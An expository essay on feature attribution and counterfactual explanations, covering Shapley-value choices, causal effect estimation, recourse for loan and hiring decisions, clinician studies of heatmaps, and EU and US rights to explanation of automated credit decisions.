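The main objection to the interventional choice is that it feeds the model impossible inputs. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) gives the example of a driver's licence held by someone under 16. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes a model with a feature that is always the product of two others, so filling it in separately almost always breaks that relationship. Training does not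 ensure that a model's outputs on such inputs are sensible, but those outputs still affect the explanation of ordinary cases. Kumar and colleagues cite work in which researchers built models that discriminated against real people but behaved differently on the artificial inputs, so that their SHAP values looked fair.

Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22, because the observational values depend on which features the analyst includes. Rozenfeld thinks the observational choice has the more serious problem because it treats correlations as if they were causes, while impossible inputs are a practical difficulty that analysts can often reduce.

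### Yellow fingers

A small invented world shows what either choice can establish. Let X₂ be how much a person smokes, X₁ how yellow their fingers are, and Y the damage to their lungs. All three have an average of 0, X₁ and X₂ have a variance of 1, and smoking causes the other two:

X₁ = 0.8 X₂ + noise,
Y = X₂ + noise.

The model's builders had no data on smoking, so it predicts lung damage from fingers alone. Their best linear model is f = 0.8 X₁. For a person with X₁ = X₂ = 1, the output is 0.8 and the average is 0, which leaves 0.8 to divide between the two features.

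| What we know | v, interventional | v, observational |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Fingers (X₁ = 1) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Smoking (X₂ = 1) | 0 | 0.64 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The 0.64 is there because people with X₂ = 1 have an average X₁ of 0.8, which the model multiplies by 0.8. With two features there are only two orders in which to reveal them, so the observational values are

fingers: ½ (0.8 − 0) + ½ (0.8 − 0.64) = 0.48,
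smoking: ½ (0.64 − 0) + ½ (0.8 − 0.8) = 0.32.

We can compare both sets of values with how this person's expected lung damage would change if we moved each variable in the world from 0, its average, to 1.

| | Fingers (X₁) | Smoking (X₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional Shapley value | 0.8 | 0 |
| Observational Shapley value | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Effect on lung damage of setting the variable to 1 | 0 | 1 |

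Neither set of Shapley values measures the causal effect. The interventional values describe the model correctly, because its output depends only on the entry for fingers. But they are completely wrong as health advice, since dyeing someone's fingers yellow doesn't hurt their lungs. The observational values give smoking some credit, though they give fingers more. If the analyst left smoking out of the explanation, the observational value for fingers would rise to the full 0.8.

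Rozenfeld's analysis explains where the 0.48 and 0.32 come from. If we assumed that yellow fingers cause smoking, we would always reveal fingers first, and the values would be 0.8 for fingers and 0 for smoking. If we assumed that smoking causes yellow fingers, we would reveal smoking first and get 0.16 and 0.64. The observational values are the average of the two, so half of the calculation assumes a false causal graph. Even the right graph gives only the effect on the model's output, which would rise by 0.64 on average if someone started smoking this much and their fingers turned yellow as a result. The damage to their lungs would rise by 1.

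### True to the model or true to the data

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice should depend on the purpose, and they give an experiment supporting each option.

In its first experiment, "True to the Model or True to the Data?" fits a logistic regression to records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending website, to predict who will default. It ranks each applicant's features by interventional and by observational Shapley values, then replaces up to ten of them, starting at the top of each ranking, with the average for all applicants. The predicted risk falls much further with the interventional ranking. This supports being "true to the model" when explaining decisions to rejected applicants, because they want to know what would change the lender's decision.

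The result follows almost from the definitions, though. For the weighted sum inside a logistic regression, a feature's interventional value is

weight × (value − average value),

which is precisely how much the sum falls when someone replaces the feature with its average. The experiment also measured only the predicted risk. It couldn't show whether people who really changed these things would repay more often.

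For the second experiment, Chen and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They chose 40 genes at random and simulated each patient's response to a drug by summing the activity of these 40 and adding noise, so they knew which genes were the causes. Then they fitted a Lasso, a linear model whose training pushes most of the weights to zero. If several genes are correlated, a Lasso tends to keep one and drop the rest, and a gene with no weight gets an interventional value of zero even if it is a real cause. Observational values divide the attribution among correlated genes, and ranking genes by these values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by interventional values. A biologist who wants a list of genes to test next may therefore prefer attributions that are "true to the data".

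Choosing a different model can have a similar effect. Chen and colleagues had less need for the observational choice when they replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated features. Their simulation was also easier than most real problems, because every cause was among the measured genes and the drug response couldn't influence any of them. In the yellow fingers example, researchers who followed an observational ranking would investigate fingers before smoking.

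Giving credit to a feature that the model ignores is sometimes useful. Chen and colleagues fitted a model of five-year mortality to survey data on 25,535 Americans without using body-mass index. The observational values still gave body-mass index some importance because it is correlated with features like waist size. An auditor could look for the same pattern to check whether a model that excludes race depends on it indirectly. Chen and colleagues add that ordinary correlation analysis can also find features that stand in for an excluded one.

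### The statistical association property

Being true to the data should at least mean that a feature with credit has something to do with the target. Haufe and colleagues turn this into a formal requirement, the statistical association property. A method has the property if

importance of feature j ≠ 0 implies that feature j and the target are statistically associated.

This is a weak demand. The association could have any cause, and yellow fingers pass easily. But a suppressor variable has no association with the target, so it should get zero. Haufe and colleagues list the methods for which they or others have proved that it doesn't:

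| Method | How it scores a feature |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope of the output |
| Integrated Gradients | Average slope between a baseline and the input |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, deep Taylor decomposition | Passes the output back through the network's layers, dividing it up at each step |
| LIME | Weight in a simple local imitation |
| Shapley values, including SHAP with either choice of v | Average change in v when the feature appears |
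| Permutation importance | Loss of accuracy after scrambling the feature |
| Pixel flipping | Loss of accuracy after removing the feature |
| Partial dependence plot | Average output at each value of the feature |
| Counterfactual explanation | Change to the feature that would alter the result |

The error can be surprisingly large. In the earlier table of invented values, X₁ = Y − X₂, and the model adds X₁ and X₂ to recover Y. Case A has X₁ = 8, X₂ = 2 and an output of 10, which is 2 below average. The interventional Shapley values are 0 for X₁, the only feature that helps predict Y on its own, and −2 for the suppressor X₂. The observational values are −1 for each.

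Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for most of these methods in a similar problem with two features. For permutation importance, the suppressor's score is zero only if the noise in the two features is uncorrelated. The covariance between feature and output, which was 0 for the suppressor in the earlier table, is also 0 for the suppressor here.

Haufe and colleagues consider the property necessary for all the main uses of attribution, including checking whether a model works as it should. The requirement seems too strong for that use. Suppose a developer wants to know whether changing the entry for age would change a score. If age is a suppressor, it would, and a method that gave age zero attribution would be misleading. The requirement makes more sense for someone who wants to learn about a disease.

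### Estimating causal effects instead

If we want to know what would change the target, we could try to estimate that directly. Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, define the feature intervention effect,

Δᵢ = E[ Y | do(Xᵢ = +1) ] − E[ Y | do(Xᵢ = −1) ],

with every feature rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then divide Δᵢ by the standard deviation of Y. For yellow fingers Δ is 0, and for smoking it is 2.

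FADO is a neural network that estimates these effects from a table of ordinary records. Flaxman and colleagues trained it on a very large number of simulated tables to predict the true effects, which they could calculate because they had written the equations behind each table. Given a new table, FADO estimates the effects of every feature at once. These estimates don't explain a model, because no other model is involved.

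Flaxman and colleagues tested it on 500 new simulated worlds of each kind, with five features each. These are the correlations between the estimates and the true effects:

| Simulated world | SHAP | FADO |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Linear, other noise | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| Polynomial | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| With a hidden confounder | 0.48 | 0.83 |

SHAP was not designed to estimate Δ, so its low scores mainly confirm that predictive importance differs from causal effect. FADO's lower score with Gaussian noise reflects a limit on what anyone can learn from records. If the noise in the smoking example is Gaussian, the same data could come from a world in which yellow fingers make people smoke and smoking damages the lungs. In that world, setting X₁ to 1 would raise the damage by 0.8 instead of 0. We know that yellow fingers don't make people smoke, but the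 table doesn't rule it out. In such cases, the best FADO can do is average over the possible worlds, weighted by how common they were in its training.

FADO also did badly in one test on data from real customers. A retailer had randomly sent people a marketing email or no email and recorded who visited its website. Flaxman and colleagues added a column containing a noisy copy of the outcome. Altering a copy can't make anyone visit a website, so its true effect is 0. SHAP ranked the copy first, which is reasonable for prediction, but FADO also gave the copy a large effect of 1.03. FADO estimated the effect of the email at −0.01, while the experiment had found 0.22.

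On the records of 124 other randomised trials, FADO's estimates of the treatment's effect had a correlation of 0.85 with the trials' own results. This test is easier because comparing the average outcomes of a trial's two groups is enough to estimate the effect. CausalPFN, a similar network designed to estimate the effect of a single treatment, reached 0.96. Flaxman and colleagues recommend FADO for ranking features and sorting causes from non-causes, but say that its estimates of effect sizes aren't accurate.

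### What attributions can't reveal about the model

Attributions can be unreliable for questions about the world, and Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that they are often unreliable for questions about the model too. Their results cover methods that are complete and linear, which include SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Linear here means that if a model adds up a separate function of each feature, every feature gets the attribution it would get on its own.

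A model f with a single feature illustrates the problem. If the baseline is 0 and the input is x = 2, completeness requires the attribution to equal f(2) − f(0), whatever values f takes between 0 and 2.

| Invented model | f(0) | f(1) | f(2) | Attribution | Effect of a small increase in x at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| Rises, then stays flat | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |
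| Rises, then falls | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | Output falls |

If x were an applicant's income and the output a credit score, the applicant couldn't tell from the attribution of 1 whether earning a little more would help. Linearity extends the problem to models with many features. Bilodeau and colleagues show that every rule for reading such attributions does no better than random guessing on some models. This is true for questions such as whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output depends on the feature at all near this input.

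The theorem applies only to classes of models flexible enough to contain functions like these, such as neural networks. It doesn't apply if we know the model is linear. It is also a worst-case result, so a particular network may be well behaved, but we can't tell from the attribution alone. Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average, in calculations with polynomials and in experiments on eight standard datasets.

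One of their examples is a study of clinical trials that interpreted near-zero Shapley values as showing that an eligibility rule had no effect on the estimated survival benefit. That inference isn't valid in general, because positive and negative contributions can cancel. They recommend deciding exactly what we want to know and then running the model many times. For the applicant, that means entering slightly higher incomes and seeing how the score changes. A plain gradient is also reliable for very small changes.

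*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), describes the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable demands. This claim is broader than Bilodeau and colleagues' result, which does not cover methods like the gradient. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) criticizes the result as unsurprising, because nobody should expect one number per feature to capture a very complicated function. It offers a proof that attribution can fail even for simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and recommends scoring groups of features together.

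Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution depends on assumptions, such as the baseline or the definition of v, and that researchers should report these assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The methods may be measuring different things, so such disagreement doesn't prove that any of them has a bug.

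### How people read attributions

In experiments by Ribeiro and colleagues, people without expertise in machine learning could use LIME's explanations to pick the classifier that would do better in the real world, and to improve a poor one by changing its features.

The evidence from medicine is less encouraging. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised study of 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The participants read about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible. They saw two cases without AI and six with a model's assessment. For three of the six, the researchers had deliberately biased the model. About half of the participants also got an attribution heatmap laid over the chest X-ray to show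 which areas had influenced the model.

| | Change in accuracy from the 73.0% baseline, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model, no heatmap | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 |
| Biased model, no heatmap | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 |

The heatmaps were supposed to help clinicians notice when the model was wrong. With the biased model, they improved accuracy by 2.3 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the real effect could be zero or moderately useful. The improvement was very probably too small to undo the harm.

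Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, describe one of the biased models, which gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. The explanations therefore contained a warning, but most of the drop in clinicians' accuracy remained. This may be because a heatmap shows where in an image the model is sensitive, but not which feature there affects its output. A bright patch over the ribs could mean bone density or the lung behind the bone. An explanation that highlights the word "Posting" in a message about religion is much harder to misread.

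Two smaller studies also found little benefit from adding attributions to an AI's advice. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors chose doses of two drugs for a series of patients. The AI's suggestions strongly influenced their choices, but adding feature importances did not increase that influence. The doctors' ratings of the explanations' usefulness were unrelated to whether the explanations had affected their prescriptions, which is a reason to be careful with surveys that ask people if they like an explanation.

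The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* covers an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a gradient-based heatmap. The last increase wasn't statistically significant.

### Are attributions only about the model?

Defenders of attribution methods can answer much of this criticism by saying that the methods were only meant to describe the model. On this view, SHAP's value of 0.8 for yellow fingers is not a flaw in the method, because the model does respond to yellow fingers, and anyone who concludes that yellow fingers damage lungs has misread the value.

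Ribeiro and colleagues define explaining a prediction as showing how the parts of an input relate to the model's prediction. Janzing and colleagues state that by causes they mean causes of a program's output, and that the real-world quantity being predicted may itself be a cause of the features. In *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models*, Khademi and Honavar (2020) use the term "causal attribution" for the effect of each input on the model's output.

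The defence is only partly accurate as history. Lundberg and Lee write in their paper's first paragraph that interpreting a model "supports understanding of the process being modeled", which is a claim about the world. Chen and colleagues recommend observational values for learning about genes. Haufe and colleagues collect other cases in which researchers use attributions to look for new scientific relationships or possible changes to patients' treatment.

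The original uses also depend on more than the model. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate LIME with a doctor who learns that a model predicted flu because of sneezing and a headache, while the absence of fatigue counted against it. The doctor is supposed to compare this list with medical knowledge and decide whether to trust the prediction. This works well if the model has picked up something absurd, but a doctor who sees a large attribution for a suppressor, which is unrelated to flu, may reject a model that is using it correctly.

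The defence is strongest when the question is about the output. A developer who finds that a program depends on the word "Posting" has learned something true about the program and can fix it without studying religion. The defence doesn't help in intensive care, where, according to Haufe and colleagues, researchers have used attributions from mortality models to identify medications as possible targets for intervention. Suppose doctors give a certain drug only to the sickest patients. A model may then assign the drug a large positive attribution, and deleting the drug from a patient's record will lower the predicted risk, as the attribution suggests, but taking the patient off the drug could be fatal.

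## Counterfactual explanations and the reasons owed to people

A rejected loan applicant who gets a list of feature attributions learns how much each entry on the form counted, but not necessarily what would have changed the decision. A counterfactual explanation names a change to the applicant's features that would have reversed it. In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) searched for such changes in three datasets on income and credit. In two of them, they found more by altering features that LIME or SHAP ranked outside the top three than by altering any of the top three.

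### The smallest change that reverses a decision

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed that organisations should give counterfactual explanations to the people they make automated decisions about. In their standard example, someone with an income of £30,000 is refused a loan and told that £45,000 would have been enough. This may help the person understand the decision, contest it or get a better result next time, and the bank doesn't have to reveal how its model works.

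Let x be the person's entries, f(x) the model's output and y′ the output the person wanted. The method looks for new entries x′ that minimise

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term penalises entries that don't lead to the desired output, and d measures how far x′ is from x. The search increases λ until the output is close enough to y′. This is similar to training a model, except that the search keeps the weights fixed and adjusts one person's data instead.

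"Smallest" depends on the choice of d. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is roughly how far a typical person's value of feature k lies from the middle value. This distance favours changing only a few features, which keeps the explanation short.

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a bank with a very simple rule. It grants a loan if

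salary + 5 × bank balance > $225,000.

An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 reaches only $200,000. If everything else stayed the same, a salary just over $100,000 would be enough, and so would a balance just over $30,000. Suppose the MAD is $20,000 for salaries and $5,000 for balances (both figures are invented). Measured in MADs, the salary would have to change by 25,000 / 20,000 = 1.25 and the balance by 5,000 / 5,000 = 1, so the explanation would mention the balance because it needs the smaller change. If the MAD for balances were $2,500, the change in the balance would count as 2 and the explanation would mention the salary instead, even though the bank's rule is the same.

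A poor choice of distance can produce nonsensical explanations. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. With an ordinary squared distance, one explanation raised a student's grade average from 2.7 to 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at about 4. With the distance above, the same student only needed a better exam score.

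For both Black students in the examples, the smallest change that would produce a different output included changing their race to White, which is good evidence that the network's predictions depend on race. But an explanation that leaves race unchanged does not show that race has no effect, because it describes only one way to get a different output.

Wachter and colleagues treat each feature as if it could change without affecting the others, rather than using a causal model of the world. They do this partly because causal models are hard to build and explain, and partly because the assumption is reasonable for finding errors in someone's data. They also say that a counterfactual explanation describes what a decision-maker believes, which need not be true. One of their examples is a person who thinks Capricorns are especially trustworthy. That person would have trusted you more if you had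 been born in early January, even though your birth date doesn't affect your honesty.

### The form, the decision and the repayment

The applicant with $25,000 in the bank could try to change the entry on the form, the bank's decision, or her real chance of repaying the loan. These don't always change together, as some invented cases show:

| What she does | Entry on the form | Decision | Real chance of repaying |
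|---|---|---|---|
| Points out that a clerk typed $25,000 instead of $35,000 | Changes | Changes | Stays the same |
| Borrows $5,100 from her brother until the bank has decided | Changes | Changes | Stays the same |
| Moves to a much better-paid and equally secure job | Changes | Changes | Probably rises |
| Insures herself against losing her job, which the form doesn't ask about | Stays the same | Stays the same | Rises |

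A counterfactual explanation is about the first two columns of results. In the case of the clerk's mistake, that is what the loan applicant needs, since her finances were fine and only the record was wrong. The explanation also correctly predicts that her brother's money will get her the loan. But if the bank treats the explanation as advice on becoming a safer borrower, it is making a claim about the last column. Chen and colleagues measured only the change in predicted risk in their loan experiment, and such a change is no evidence for that claim.

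### Advice when one feature affects another

Algorithmic recourse refers to the actions a person can take to reverse an automated decision. Karimi and colleagues argue that a counterfactual explanation is often poor advice even for someone who cares only about the decision, because it describes the situation the applicant has to reach but not how to reach it. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) states that explaining a decision requires knowing how the inputs affect the prediction, while recommending an action also requires knowing how the inputs affect one another.

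Karimi and colleagues assume that people in their example save 30% of their salary:

balance = 0.3 × salary + background.

The background stands for everything else that affects the balance. To predict what a pay rise would do for this applicant, they follow the same three steps as in the example of Mary and the aspirin. Her figures imply a background of 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = $2,500. We keep that fixed and set her salary to $85,000. Her balance then becomes 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = $28,000, and the bank's formula gives

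85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = $225,000.

So she needs a rise of just over $10,000, whereas the rise in the counterfactual explanation was just over $25,000. Karimi and colleagues look for the interventions that change the decision with the least effort, once all the consequences have followed, rather than for the nearest set of entries.

Ignoring the connections between features can also make advice fail. In Karimi and colleagues' second example, a team wants a better rice harvest and a model recommends a field at a higher altitude. If each 100 metres of altitude lowers the temperature by 1°C, the move changes temperature as well as altitude, and the predicted harvest may not improve. They prove that changing only the features named in a counterfactual explanation will, in general, produce exactly the promised situation only if none of those features affects any other feature.

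They also tried the method on German credit records. For a 32-year-old man whom a model rated as risky, the nearest counterfactual was being 38. The intervention requiring the least effort was to wait one year and ask for $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period from 24 months to 22. They estimated that this would take 42% less effort than reaching the counterfactual.

Effort is hard to measure. In the loan example, their formula treats saving another $5,000 as about twice as hard as getting a $10,000 pay rise, and many people would disagree. Getting the causal knowledge is a bigger problem. For the German records, they chose the causal graph themselves and estimated the equations by linear regression. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) argues that nobody can guarantee recourse without the true equations. A bank that wrongly believed people save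 30% of any pay rise would promise loans to applicants whom its own model would then reject.

### Winning acceptance without lowering the risk

The causal graph of Karimi and colleagues contains salary, savings and the bank's decision, but not repayment. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, consider this a serious omission. They argue that recourse should lead to both acceptance, meaning a favourable decision, and improvement, meaning a favourable change in the target.

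In their main example, a hospital uses a model to keep out visitors who probably have Covid. In the simulated data, vaccination strongly protects against infection, and infection usually causes symptoms. The model has learned to admit everyone without symptoms, so the easiest way for a visitor with symptoms to get in is to suppress them, for example with cough drops. About 95% of visitors with symptoms are infected, so the model is right about 95% of the time when it turns them away. If they all suppress their symptoms, the model admits them all, although the same 95% are still infected, and its accuracy for this group falls to about 5%.

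The advice may also stop working. If the hospital retrains the model on data that include visitors who took cough drops, symptoms become a weaker sign of infection. The new model admits only vaccinated people without symptoms, so unvaccinated visitors who suppressed their symptoms are turned away.

König and colleagues propose to choose an action a by its probability of improving the target, given what we know about the person beforehand:

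γ(a) = P(Y = 1 after the action | do(a), x before the action).

Y = 1 is the good outcome, such as being free of Covid or repaying a loan. The method recommends the easiest action for which γ, the probability that Y = 1 after the action, is high enough, say at least 95%. It never recommends changing something that has no effect on Y, so it would suggest vaccination instead of cough drops.

They also want people who improve to be accepted. If the model's average output after the action equals γ, and the model accepts anyone whose output is above a threshold t, then

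probability of acceptance ≥ (γ − t) / (1 − t).

With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, this gives at least 0.45 / 0.5 = 90%.

König and colleagues compared the three kinds of advice in simulations. In one, an employer looks for skilled programmers partly by their profiles on GitHub, a website where programmers publish code. These are the results when they asked for 95% certainty from the second and third methods:

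| Simulation and method | Improved | Accepted | Accepted by a retrained model | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, nearest counterfactual | 0% | 100% | 76% | 1.3 |
| Hiring, causal recourse | 0% | 100% | 66% | 0.1 |
| Hiring, improvement-focused | 98% | 98% | 98% | 11.2 |
| Covid, nearest counterfactual | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.6 |
| Covid, causal recourse | 0% | 100% | 99% | 0.5 |
| Covid, improvement-focused | 95% | 95% | 95% | 2.0 |

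In the hiring simulation, the first two methods only recommended that applicants polish their profiles, for example by publishing more changes to their code. The third recommended getting a degree or more experience. Accounting for the causal relations between features didn't help applicants improve, because it only made it easier to get a favorable prediction from the model.

König and colleagues conclude that advice aimed only at acceptance will probably stop working once the model is retrained. The hiring figures partly support this, but the Covid figures don't, since nearly everyone was still accepted after retraining. This retraining used the original data, which included no visitors who had taken cough drops, so it was a milder test than the one in which cough drops stopped working.

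An applicant may reasonably prefer the easier advice, which took about a hundredth of the effort in the hiring simulation. König and colleagues grant that gaming a model can be justified if the model serves a morally questionable purpose. But they also give employers a good reason not to offer this advice. An employer that promises to hire anyone who follows it commits itself to hiring unqualified people, and without that promise, applicants may waste their time.

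Their method requires knowing what causes the target, and the simpler version also assumes that no hidden factor affects two of the variables. A bank would have to know what makes people repay loans. That is an explanation of the world, and the bank can't get it from the model it uses to predict repayment.

Recommendations for improvement are also the wrong thing to give someone who wants to contest a decision. That person needs an explanation that is faithful to the model, whereas a recommendation has to be right about the world. König and colleagues imagine someone being turned away from an event because a model associates their country of origin with Covid. Advice to get vaccinated would be medically sound, but it would hide the reason for the decision.

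### What has to stay fixed

Suppose the bank tells the applicant that a salary just over $85,000 would be enough. She gets the pay rise but spends some of her savings, and the bank refuses her again. The explanation was correct only if her savings rose with her salary. *Causal Explanations and XAI* (Beckers, 2022) defines several kinds of explanation that state such conditions explicitly, though the definitions assume complete knowledge of the causal model.

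A **sufficient explanation** consists of some values X = x and a set of variables N such that, if X has the value x and nobody interferes with N, the outcome follows whatever anyone does to the remaining variables. In Beckers's version of the loan example, the balance is 30% of the salary plus an initial deposit. A balance of $45,001 is sufficient by itself, because five times that exceeds $225,000. A salary of $50,000 and a deposit of $25,000 give a balance of $40,000 and a total of $250,000, but they are sufficient only if the applicant leaves the balance alone. If she spends $20,000 of it, the total falls to $150,000.

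A **counterfactual explanation** compares two values of a variable. X = x rather than x′ explains the outcome if, with some other values W = w held fixed and N left alone, x is sufficient for what happened and x′ is sufficient for a different outcome. For example, a salary of $75,000 rather than just over $85,000 explains the refusal, given a deposit of $2,500 and provided that nobody tampers with the balance. Wachter and colleagues' version is the special case in which every other feature stays fixed.

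An **actual cause** is part of a good sufficient explanation, meaning one with no superfluous conditions. X = x rather than x′ is an actual cause if replacing x with x′ would require adding further conditions to the explanation. Beckers's example is an applicant with a salary of $250,000 and a deposit of $50,000. The deposit is enough to get the loan at any salary, so there is no counterfactual explanation in terms of salary. Yet the salary of $250,000 rather than $200,000 is an actual cause of the approval, because at $250,000 the applicant could spend all the savings and still get the loan, but at $200,000 some savings would have to remain. Knowing this would help an applicant who is thinking of changing jobs.

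The definition also excludes some bad advice, such as starting a fire to protect a building. Suppose a short circuit starts a fire in an office, the sprinklers put it out, and the building survives. The fire and working sprinklers are together sufficient for the building's survival, but the absence of a fire would have been sufficient even without the sprinklers. The fire is therefore not an actual cause of the building's survival.

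Beckers proves that these distinctions largely disappear if no feature affects another. Real features do affect each other, so the distinctions matter. But the outcome in the loan example is the bank's decision, so even a perfect explanation of this kind shows an applicant how to get the loan, not how to become someone who repays it.

### What the law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data. Under Article 15(1)(h), people subject to certain automated decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about what this means. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues thought it required only a general description of the system. They pointed out that the GDPR mentions explaining a particular decision only in a recital, an introductory passage that isn't binding.

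Two cases about credit scores have since settled much of this. The first, summarised by the law firm Arthur Cox, was a 2023 judgment on the German credit agency SCHUFA. The EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract with someone. Otherwise the agency could say that it only calculates scores, and the company could say that it doesn't know how they are calculated.

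The second case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her good credit score made the refusal hard to understand. The CJEU's press release on case C-203/22, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that she was entitled to an explanation that would let her understand and challenge the decision.

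The agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, but it doesn't have to hand over the algorithm, as Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* notes. A complicated formula would be of little use to most people. The customer must be able to see which of her personal data the agency used. If the agency thinks this would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to an authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025).

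The judges also suggested that it could be enough to tell a person to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result, which is very close to a counterfactual explanation. Article 15 therefore covers both the system and the person's circumstances, but only the circumstances used in the decision. The agency doesn't have to explain why people with certain data fail to pay their phone bills.

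Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation. If an organisation uses a high-risk AI system for a decision that seriously affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right also concerns both the system and the person. The industry association Leaseurope notes that systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, Article 86 can apply when a human makes the final decision with the help of an AI system. It does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

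As of December 2026, lawyers could dispute whether a rejected applicant can use the Article 86 right before 2 December 2027. Most of the AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed many duties for high-risk systems. *EU AI Act high-risk deadline moved to 2 December 2027* dates the member states' final approval to 29 June 2026. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, explains that the delay concerns Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading the right has applied since August. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III, which is delayed.

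American law is older and more specific. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. If the lender uses a scoring system, the reasons must be factors that the system actually scored, and saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough. The Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires a lender that relied on a credit score to disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it.

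These rules are mainly about the person's circumstances, and about the system only where they identify what it scored. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender can write "length of residence" without explaining that the applicant has lived at the address for too short a time. It must also name a real reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if the applicant can't see what that has to do with repaying a loan. The lender must be honest about the rule it used, but it doesn't have to know whether the factor has any causal connection to repayment.

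### Why is this the rule?

Someone who reads "age of car" on a refusal letter may well ask why a bank should care. Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas discuss this kind of question in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), where they separate two problems that people often treat as one. A model is inscrutable if nobody can work out the rule it uses to make decisions. It is nonintuitive if people can see the rule but not why it makes sense. Explaining the rule solves the first problem but may not solve the second.

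The bank in the loan example discloses its whole rule, which fits on one line, and any applicant can check the sum. An applicant can still fairly ask why a dollar in the bank counts five times as much as a dollar of salary. The reason may be a correlation (past borrowers with savings repaid more often), a cause (savings help people keep paying when they lose their jobs), or a commercial aim (the bank wants customers with large deposits). These reasons would justify the rule to different degrees, but the formula is the same in all three cases.

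According to Selbst and Barocas, people usually judge a disclosed rule by intuition. They accept that a lender counts missed payments because they can think of a story that connects missed payments with default. Intuition works badly with machine learning, which organisations often use precisely because it finds patterns nobody would have guessed. Whether a rule seems odd or familiar doesn't show whether it is accurate or fair. The pneumonia patients also show that a plausible story about a correlation can be wrong.

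Selbst and Barocas want organisations to explain how they developed a model as well as how it works, including which target they chose, where the data came from and which alternatives they rejected. For example, stating the rule behind the health-care score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied more clearly would not have justified using costs to measure who was sick.

A justification doesn't have to be causal. An insurer can defend a forecast by showing that it is accurate, and a university can defend a rule that favours local students by pointing to its purpose. But if the bank defends its formula by saying that savings protect people from default, it is making a causal claim about the world and needs evidence from outside the model.

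### Planning a life around the rule

The discussion so far has concerned people who have already received a decision. Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, is more concerned with people who have not applied yet. In Vaassen's example, a system called GOV-1 fills all government jobs. It chooses better candidates than any human committee, it isn't biased, the public trusts it, and rejected candidates can have their applications checked in another way. But nobody knows how it weighs the answers on its questionnaire, so a student who hopes to work for the government can't tell whether to take an extra maths course, spend a year abroad or keep a post in the student union.

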